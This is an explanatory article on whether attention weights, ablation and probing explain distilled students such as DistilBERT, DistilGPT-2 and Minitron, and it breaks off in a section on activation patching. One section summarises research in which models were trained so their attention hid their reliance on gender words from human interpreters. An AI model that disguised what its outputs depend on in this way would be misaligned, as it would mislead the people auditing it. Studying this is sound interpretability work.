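# Whether attention patterns explain what distilled language models do and how accurate they are

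## What are attention heads, and what does distillation pass on?

A distilled language model, called the student, is trained to reproduce the behaviour of another, usually larger, model, called the teacher. Developers usually distil models to cut costs. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than its teacher, Google's language model BERT, and keeps 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks.

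Researchers often study how such a student works by examining its attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one word to another. They check which words a head attends to, delete the head to see what the student can no longer do, or search for its counterpart in the teacher. Whether these methods explain the student depends on what a head computes and how much of the teacher's computation distillation passes on.

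### How a head computes its output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture used by BERT and nearly all later language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. Every layer contains a set of attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Heads and blocks add their outputs to each position's vector. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

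Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it can read. It divides the results by the square root of the key length, d_k, and puts them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights summing to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

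$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax term is the attention pattern, with one row of weights per position. Queries and keys determine the pattern, and values determine what the head copies. In GPT-style models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions; in BERT, it can also attend to later ones.

For example, when a single head processes "the cat slept", its query at "slept" might be (2, 0, 1, 1). Each key has 4 components, so the divisor is √4 = 2.

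| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 2) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.335, 1.575). Another learned matrix converts this average to the length of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. If the stream held (3, −1) at "slept" and the matrix left the average unchanged, the new vector would be (3.335, 0.575).

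If only the value of "the" changes, from (1, 0) to (10, 0), the attention pattern stays the same, so a picture of it would not show the change. But the head's output becomes (1.145, 1.575), and about four fifths of the first coordinate now comes from "the", the word with the smallest weight.

Real models run many heads in parallel. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight per layer, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. The model adds their outputs together, so later layers receive a mixture and may amplify, ignore or cancel what any one head contributed. Vaswani and colleagues nonetheless suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, because individual heads seemed to perform different tasks. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) goes further and treats each attention weight as a direct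 indication of importance, which other researchers dispute.

### What the student has to match

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the student is from some target. What distillation passes on depends a good deal on that target.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the teacher's output probabilities. A network first gives each possible output i a raw score, or logit, z_i, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues added a temperature T:

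$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6% at T = 1, and 52.2%, 28.6% and 19.2% at T = 5. The higher temperature brings out the ranking of the wrong answers, which is where much of the information sits. In their example, a good image classifier will rarely take a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will make that mistake far more often than it takes the car for a carrot. The student learns to match these softened probabilities at the same temperature, usually with a smaller term for the correct label:

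$$L_{\text{logit}}=T^{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}\right)+\alpha\,L_{\text{label}}$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. Hinton and colleagues write the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from this by an amount that does not depend on the student. The factor T² offsets how much the gradients shrink at high temperature, and α sets the weight of the label term.

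Distillation can transfer a lot. On handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 test errors, while a smaller student network, trained alone and without regularisation, made 146. When the student also trained on the teacher's soft targets, it made 74. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s. After its bias against that digit was corrected, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

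Logit distillation uses only the teacher's outputs, not its internal computations. The gradient of the soft-target term, including its factor T², with respect to each student logit is T(q_i − p_i), where q_i is the student's softened probability, p_i is the teacher's, and T is the temperature. Two students with entirely different attention heads but the same outputs would therefore have the same loss. Hinton and colleagues intended this, since they define a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs that doesn't depend on any particular set of parameters. The student's heads can compute anything as long as the whole network produces roughly the same probabilities as the teacher.

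Attention distillation adds a term that compares patterns. In general form,

$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_{(i,j)} D\left(A_i^{\text{teacher}},\,A_j^{\text{student}}\right)$$

where A is a head's attention pattern, D is a measure of distance such as the squared difference, and the sum runs over pairs of heads that the developers choose. They have to choose, because a student often has fewer heads than its teacher. Of the losses described here, this is the only one that constrains individual heads directly, and even then it fixes only half of what a head does. The two versions of the "cat" head above have identical patterns, so L_att between them is zero, although they write different vectors.

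Some developers match internal vectors instead. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on soft targets and on BERT's own task of guessing masked words, and added a term that aligns the direction of the student's hidden vectors with the teacher's. That term acts on the residual stream, where the contributions of heads and feed-forward blocks are mixed together, so it constrains their sum but not what each head or block contributes. Removing the term reduced accuracy, lowering the GLUE score by 1.46 points, compared with 2.96 for removing the soft targets and 0.31 for removing the masked-word task.

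The loosest method is to train on text that the teacher wrote. Developers collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student to predict them token by token:

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_t \log p^{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token the teacher produced at step t. The student receives only that token, not the teacher's probabilities. The teacher and student can have different vocabularies and architectures, and the loss has no term for attention heads.

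### The students that recur

A few students account for much of the research.

| Student | Teacher | How the student differs | What it had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66M parameters | BERT-base, 110M | Half the layers | Soft targets, masked words, hidden-vector directions |
| DistilGPT-2, 82M | GPT-2, 124M | 6 layers instead of 12 | Soft targets and next words |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, 4.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 layers instead of 32 | Output probabilities only |
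| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, several sizes | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Separate models, already pre-trained | Text the teacher wrote |

Researchers favour DistilGPT-2 for close study because it is small enough for them to examine every head. Its training combines a language-modelling loss with a distillation loss, according to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026). It also started from copies of some of the teacher's layers, so its heads may resemble the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the loss. DistilGPT-2 is clearly weaker than its teacher, GPT-2. Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* page gives it a perplexity of 21.1 on a standard Wikipedia test, against 16.3 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

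The Minitron students come from the chip maker Nvidia. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the rest by logit distillation, producing two versions of about the same size. The Depth version lacks 16 consecutive layers, including their heads. The Width version keeps all 32 layers and every head but has narrower vectors. Haskins and Adams (2025) used the Depth version in *Distilled Circuits*, which compares teachers and students component by component.

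The reasoning students are a different case. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a Chinese model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers strengthened this behavior by rewarding correct final answers. They used the model's output to train smaller models, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the training set for the Qwen students at about 800,000 samples. The students already had their own attention heads before distillation, and the teacher's attention mechanism has a different design, so there is no obvious way to pair a student's head with one of the teacher's.

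### Explaining an answer and explaining a score

The claim that attention "explains" a student can mean that it explains why the student gave a certain answer or why one student scores higher than another. People often mistakenly treat evidence for the first claim as support for the second.

Haskins and Adams give a good example of explaining an answer. They tested GPT-2 (the teacher) and DistilGPT-2 (the student) on prompts in which numbers count upwards ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."), and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next number minus that of the last number in the prompt. The average was 6.12 for the teacher, which makes the correct number about 455 times as likely as the wrong one, and 3.75 for the student, which makes it about 43 times as likely. They then identified a circuit in each model, a set of heads and feed-forward blocks that seemed to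 produce the answer, and replaced its outputs with averages from corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell to −0.28 in the teacher and −0.31 in the student, so the wrong number became slightly more likely than the correct one in both. This is decent evidence that the student's answers on this task depend on its circuit.

The removal experiment does not explain why the intact teacher's margin is 2.37 larger than the student's. Both models need their circuits, and their margins are nearly the same without them. The difference must come from how well the circuits work or from the parts of the model around them, but the experiment was not designed to find its source. A larger margin also does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a model with a margin of 3.75 on every prompt would already get every prompt right.

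The Depth and Width versions of Minitron had the same teacher, the same loss and the same 94 billion tokens of retraining. On GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic word problems, Sreenivas and colleagues measured 16.8% for Depth and 41.2% for Width, compared with 48.6% for the teacher. Even a complete and correct trace of the heads behind one of the Depth student's correct answers might not explain the 24-point gap between the students, because the Width student might use heads just like them. To explain the gap, one would have to find a difference between the two students and show that changing it changes the score.

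Attention heads are one possible explanation, since Width has twice as many as Depth, but Depth also has half as many feed-forward blocks. The distillation loss may also have suited Depth less well. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which set out the Minitron recipe, recommends matching intermediate states as well as logits when developers remove a large share of the layers, but Sreenivas and colleagues matched only logits.

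Later training also changes the scores. After Nvidia's further tuning on mathematics, code and instructions, Depth reached 71.1% on GSM8K and Width 79.8%, and Depth moved slightly ahead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the untuned models were tested with five worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones with none. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same Depth checkpoint reached only 23.9% on GSM8K after a different round of fine-tuning. The number of layers and heads was the same each time, so architecture alone cannot explain the large difference in the Depth student's accuracy.

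### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations of either sort can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In practice, a faithful explanation of a neural network's prediction identifies what the computation depended on. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the model made the forecast.

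An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of how good an explanation looks, or on how well users perform with it. They mention attention specifically, saying that the claim that it makes a model "inherently interpretable" has to be tested like any other.

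One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, if a student matched its teacher's outputs exactly, any method that explained the two differently would be unfaithful by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption is true. Logit distillation gives some reason to doubt it, because the loss rewards matching outputs however the student produces them. Haskins and Adams report that students reorganise, compress and discard parts of the teacher's internal mechanisms. This is not a strict counterexample, since the students they examined do not match their teachers' outputs exactly, but it makes similar outputs weak evidence of similar internal reasoning.

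Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a large network will be completely faithful, because explanations simplify and so must be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can change with the task and the model.

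## Do attention weights show which words an answer depended on?

An attention pattern gives every word a weight, so it looks like a complete explanation. In 2019 several groups of researchers began testing whether such explanations are faithful. Most of them used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced for most language tasks. Their usual model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text one word at a time in both directions and produces a vector for each word that also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into an answer. This model has one attention pattern per text, while the smallest GPT-2 has 144.

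### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the words of each test text by attention and compared the ranking with two other measures of importance. The first, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if a word's input changed very slightly while the attention weights stayed the same. The second, leave-one-out, measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted.

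The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. The table gives the average τ between attention and gradients, with a range where the classes differ. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

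| Dataset | BiLSTM | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (sentiment of full reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Low agreement doesn't show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not a ground truth. They also admit that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order could lower τ even if the measures agreed on the few words that matter. But the same noise should have affected the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by over 0.2 on average. Agreement was much higher for the simpler model, which suggests that the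 BiLSTM's mixing of words is a large part of the problem. Its vector for "film" may contain much information about "terrible", so a weight on that vector isn't necessarily a weight on the word "film".

### Substituting other weights

Jain and Wallace next kept a trained model's word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They randomly shuffled the weights 100 times per text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured how far apart two sets of weights were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words.

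In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". Weights concentrated on "was" instead produced the same score of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is positive, and shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, the search often found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. The clearest exception was patients the model classed as diabetic. A few words in their records signal the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

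Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the trained model would never have produced the substituted weights. A component trained together with the rest of the network computes the real weights, and Jain and Wallace bypassed that component. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the real weights aren't a false explanation just because other weights give the same output. The model reduces an IMDB review, which has 179 words on average, to one score, so it would be odd if only one set of weights could produce that score.

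This objection seems right for the adversarial search, since an optimiser can find combinations of weights that no model would use. It is weaker for the shuffles. If randomly shuffling the weights barely changes the score, the score did not depend much on "waste" having the largest weight. It may still have depended on the word "waste", because the BiLSTM could have copied the word's negative meaning into the vectors of its neighbours. The substitution test can therefore show whether the score depended on the weights, but not which words it depended on.

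### Deleting what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted attention weights instead. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, choosing from five or ten possible answers. Many of the models attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith set a weight in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the model again.

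Deleting the item with the most attention usually changed the output more than deleting a random one. This is evidence that attention weights show what an answer depended on, but the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. Across the four datasets, neither deletion changed the predicted class for 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, although these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Redundancy explains some of this, because if three sentences each reveal that a question is about sport, deleting any one of them doesn't change the prediction.

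To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith deleted items from most to least attended until the decision changed. They then repeated the procedure with items ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. If the gradient ranking needs fewer deletions, attention did not put the decisive items at the top. In each of the 16 models they tested that mix context into each word's vector before attending, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Models that attended directly to hundreds of words often kept their decision until a large share of the words had been deleted.

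Here too, the results depended on how much context each word's vector included. Decisions changed after fewer deletions in models whose vectors included only a couple of neighbouring words on either side, and after fewer still in models whose vectors included none. In this last group, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

This test can show that attention is a worse guide than some alternative, but not how far it is from the best one, because finding the smallest decisive set would require trying every combination. The test also suits classifiers better than language models. Serrano and Smith point out that almost any deletion might change a language model's top choice, because there are tens of thousands of possible next tokens. A test on a language model therefore needs a finer measure, such as the logit difference.

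### Retraining with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted tests that treat attention as part of a trained model. They first retrained BiLSTMs with attention fixed to be equal for every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960, and 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped both datasets because learned attention can't explain much about a task that the model does about as well without it. On the Diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, which makes it a fairer test.

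They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies from that alone. It varied little on SST but a lot on the texts without a diabetes diagnosis, so Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those texts are less surprising than they seem.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network, which processed each word separately, using frozen attention weights from a trained BiLSTM. On Diabetes, the simpler network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's. On IMDB, the scores were 0.863, 0.888 and 0.905. The BiLSTM's weights clearly contain useful information about which words matter for the task. But these scores don't establish whether the weights faithfully explain the BiLSTM. It computed them after reading the whole text, so they could also contain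 information about the answer.

The last test is the most relevant to distillation, although Wiegreffe and Pinter do not use the word. They trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention away. In teacher–student terms, the loss was

$$L=\text{TVD}\left(\hat{y}^{\text{student}},\hat{y}^{\text{teacher}}\right)-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\alpha^{\text{student}}\,\|\,\alpha^{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

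Here ŷ is a prediction, α is a set of attention weights, and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A larger λ pushes the attention further from the teacher's. The method combines output distillation with the opposite of attention distillation. In the table, "distance" is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the teacher's attention.

| Dataset | Outputs matched only (λ = 0) | Attention pushed away | Attention pushed furthest |
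|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | F1 0.779, distance 0.098 | F1 0.775, distance 0.409 | F1 0.643, distance 0.693 |
| Anemia | F1 0.936, distance 0.056 | F1 0.942, distance 0.481 | F1 0.872, distance 0.693 |
| SST | F1 0.816, distance 0.075 | F1 0.823, distance 0.514 | F1 0.811, distance 0.653 |
| IMDB | F1 0.906, distance 0.043 | F1 0.906, distance 0.405 | F1 0.885, distance 0.691 |

When the loss rewarded only matching outputs, the student's attention still stayed close to the teacher's. Their shared architecture presumably helped, and a student with half the layers might behave differently. But the students in the middle column attended quite differently and were about as accurate, so matching outputs did not require similar attention. Changing the attention as much as possible hurt performance substantially on Diabetes and hardly at all on SST, so the answer also depends on the task.

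Wiegreffe and Pinter defend ordinary attention by pointing out that the altered weights worked poorly in the simpler network. On SST, that network scored 0.592 with the altered weights and 0.812 with uniform weights, though on Anemia the altered weights worked as well as the originals. Ordinary training does seem to find weights that suit the task. But the altered students did use their strange weights, so a faithful explanation of one of them would have to report those weights, even if they don't help another model.

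### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide which words they used. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the normal loss:

$$R=-\lambda\log\left(1-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}\alpha_i\right)$$

The penalty grows as the total attention weight on the forbidden words approaches 1. In one task, the models had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Gender was a strong clue in the data, and the forbidden words were those that reveal gender.

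BERT gave the gender words 13.9% of its attention before the penalty, averaged over heads, and less than 0.001% after it. Accuracy was 97.2% both times. Removing the gender words from the data lowered accuracy to 95.0%, so the penalised model was still using them. Stronger evidence comes from another task, in which Pruthi and colleagues attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the whole review. BERT still judged the sentiment correctly about 90% of the time with almost no attention on the review, but did no better than chance when the review was removed.

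Two simpler models show how this is possible. Pruthi and colleagues trained them to recognise gender from pronouns, then set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still got more than 99% right because it had already moved the information into neighbouring vectors. The other model, which doesn't mix information between words, fell to about 50% accuracy. It had relied on the pronouns directly and had made their vectors longer to offset their small attention weights.

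Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights showed ordinary attention, and none when they showed manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The sample is very small, but the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful.

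The experiment shows that an attention pattern means less once training has targeted the pattern itself. Attention distillation also targets the pattern, though without any intent to deceive. If a student's weights resemble the teacher's because it was trained to match them, the resemblance is weaker evidence that both models use the words in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary students have misleading attention, because nobody distils a model with the experiment's penalty.

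### Saliency methods

Someone who only wants to know which words mattered may not need attention at all. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that input saliency methods were designed for this purpose and do it better. A saliency method scores each input word by its effect on the final output. Leave-one-out is one such method. Another, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's own input vector:

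$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i}f_c(x_{1:n})\cdot x_i$$

where f_c is the model's score for answer c and x_i is the input vector of word i.

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the input contributes to the output, rather than how sensitive the output is to it. Suppose the output is 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2. The output is more sensitive to a, because the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b. But a contributes only 0.3 to the output, while b contributes 2. A third method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for an important word.

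According to Bastings and Filippova, the main advantage of saliency methods over attention is that they usually cover the whole path from the input words to the answer. Attention covers only one step of that path, and by then the vectors may already contain information from other words. Attention takes slightly less computation to obtain, but a gradient needs only one additional backward pass through the network.

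Saliency methods also have problems. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word is missing. Some methods give unreliable results, and a list of scores reveals little about how the model combined the words. The scores also cannot identify which head moved a piece of information, which many studies of distilled students try to find out. Bastings and Filippova call the role of attention a legitimate subject of research, but they object to using the weights as scores for words. The evidence from recurrent networks supports that objection.

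### What changes in a transformer

The results from recurrent models don't apply directly to BERT, GPT-2 or their students. A transformer has many attention heads, and different heads may give the most weight to different words for the same answer. Averaging their weights gives a single pattern, but it counts a head that affects the answer the same as one whose output later layers don't use.

Transformers also mix information between positions at every layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each vector inside BERT. The word at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Even so, a simple linear map could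 identify the right input word from 93% of the final vectors. So when a late attention head attends to the position of "cat", the word "cat" can usually be recovered from the vector there, but most of that vector comes from other words.

A further difficulty is the length of the vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

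$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where α_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the value vector at position j after the head's output matrix. The contribution of position j is the whole product, so they measure its length, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. Suppose that a head gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and that their transformed value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The word with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much.

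Real differences are usually smaller. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that a typical vector's length was within about 22% of its head's average, though in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The correction matters most for tokens with large weights and short vectors. The best example is BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Its weight is often very large, but the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), and its contribution is generally small. For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

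Researchers call a token that collects weight in this way an attention sink. In GPT-style models it is typically the first token, which every later position can attend to. A head's weights have to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is useful, and putting it on a position with a very short value vector barely changes the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret attention to BERT's separator as this kind of "no-op". A heat map would make the sink look like the most important token in the text. Two heads that put most of their weight on the first token when inactive will also look alike, even if they do unrelated things when active.

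Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on translation, using sentences in which human annotators had marked which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the highest attention weight gave an alignment error of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. The improvement is useful, but the measure covers only the head's own output. Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, or both can have little effect on later layers.

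Brunner and colleagues raise a more abstract problem, which they call identifiability. If a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have components, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same output. Take a head whose values are single numbers, and three words with values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In general, write T for the matrix of transformed value vectors and A for the attention pattern. Any change Ã with ÃT = 0 leaves the output alone:

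$$(A+\tilde{A})\,T=AT$$

The new weights must also be positive and sum to 1, which is generally possible once there are at least two more tokens than components. BERT's heads have 64 components, so the problem begins at 66 tokens, or a few sentences of text.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention pattern that has no effect, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak on the separator token. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that their proof treats the weights as free to take any value, although queries and keys generate them. The number of alternative patterns a head could produce therefore depends heavily on the length of its keys. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts the original proof but points out that effective attention may no longer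 be a set of probabilities, and proposes a different correction that keeps it one.

Non-identifiability matters less when explaining a single answer than when comparing a student with its teacher. For a single answer, the weights the model used can be read directly, without inferring them from the output. But a student's and teacher's attention patterns can differ in ways that don't affect either head's output, and a distance between the patterns still counts those differences.

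### Blocking attention

The best argument for using attention weights as evidence is that the model computes its answer with them. If a head gives a position a weight of exactly zero, that position contributes nothing through that head. Researchers can also set a weight to zero themselves and see whether the answer changes, which tests the weight's effect instead of just reading its value. When Pruthi and colleagues did this to the model with no mixing, accuracy fell from about 99% to 50%, which is strong evidence that the model had been getting the pronouns through attention.

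Attention also matters more on some tasks than the classification experiments suggest. In English-to-German translation with a recurrent network, Pruthi and colleagues found that uniform attention weights lowered BLEU, a measure of similarity to a human translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. Bastings and Filippova therefore warn that results from text classifiers may not hold for tasks where attention is essential.

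They also report an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while keeping every other variable in the network constant. This requirement seems too strict. Changing an attention weight leaves the input and the earlier layers as they were, and the changes it causes after that point are the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

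However, blocking attention to a word supports only a narrow conclusion. The BiLSTM that kept 99% accuracy after losing its attention to the pronouns had another route for the same information, and a transformer has far more routes. Blocking one head from attending to "cat" doesn't stop other heads from attending to it, and later heads can get information about it from every position that attended to it earlier. The student may therefore still depend on the word even if its answer stays the same. A changed answer shows that the student depended on that head attending to that position, provided that the change wasn't just a reaction to an unnatural set of weights. Rescaling the remaining weights, as Serrano and Smith did, reduces that risk. Removing a whole head is a less precise version of the same experiment, since it stops the head from attending to anything.

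## What do removing a head and training a probe each prove?

Removing a head, called ablation, tests whether a model's answer depends on that head's output. Probing tests whether a small classifier can read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. Researchers use both methods on distilled models, and the results of either are easy to overinterpret.

### What to put in the head's place

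Later layers need a vector from every head, so a researcher who removes a head has to replace its output with something. The simplest choice is a vector of zeros. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by multiplying each head's output by a number ξ, normally 1, and setting ξ to 0 for the head they removed.

But zero is an arbitrary value, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a sort of constant. Suppose a head writes 11 when a text is about a woman and 9 when it is about a man, and the next layer subtracts 10 to get +1 or −1. If the head's output is set to zero, the next layer gets −10, which no text would produce. The model may then fail because of this strange value, even if it did not use the information about gender.

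Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. In this example the average is 10, so the next layer gets 0. This removes the information that varies between the texts and keeps whatever they have in common, so the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In every such sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over them would still contain that fact, which the model needs for the task. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

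The average can also be a value the head never produces, as 10 is here. Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's output on another text, which would be 9 or 11. A single replacement may be unusual or happen to favour the right answer, so researchers average the results over several. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between them. Even then, the head's output comes from one text and the rest of the residual stream from another, and perhaps no text would produce that combination. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, think this problem is fundamental to ablation and probably hard to avoid.

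Zeroing causes a further problem because it changes the length of the residual stream. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. If removing a head reduces the factor to S′, everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

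where the logit is that of the correct next token and DE is the head's direct effect, meaning the amount that its output adds to that logit without passing through later components. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.2 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2, or about +0.1. The logit of the correct token goes up even though the head had been supporting it.

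Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head most supported the correct answer. Replacing the head's output with a resampled output lowered the factor on 90.66% of these tokens, compared with 98.75% for the mean output and 100% for zeros. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the factor fixed.

### Patching

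Activation patching uses a replacement from a carefully chosen text. A researcher might run GPT-2 on the sentence above, where the answer is "Mary", and on a version in which Mary gives the drink, where the answer is "John". Copying one head's output from the first run into the second shows how far that output alone moves the answer back towards "Mary". A common measure is the share of the logit difference (here, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John") that returns:

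$$\text{share restored}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{second}}}{LD_{\text{first}}-LD_{\text{second}}}$$

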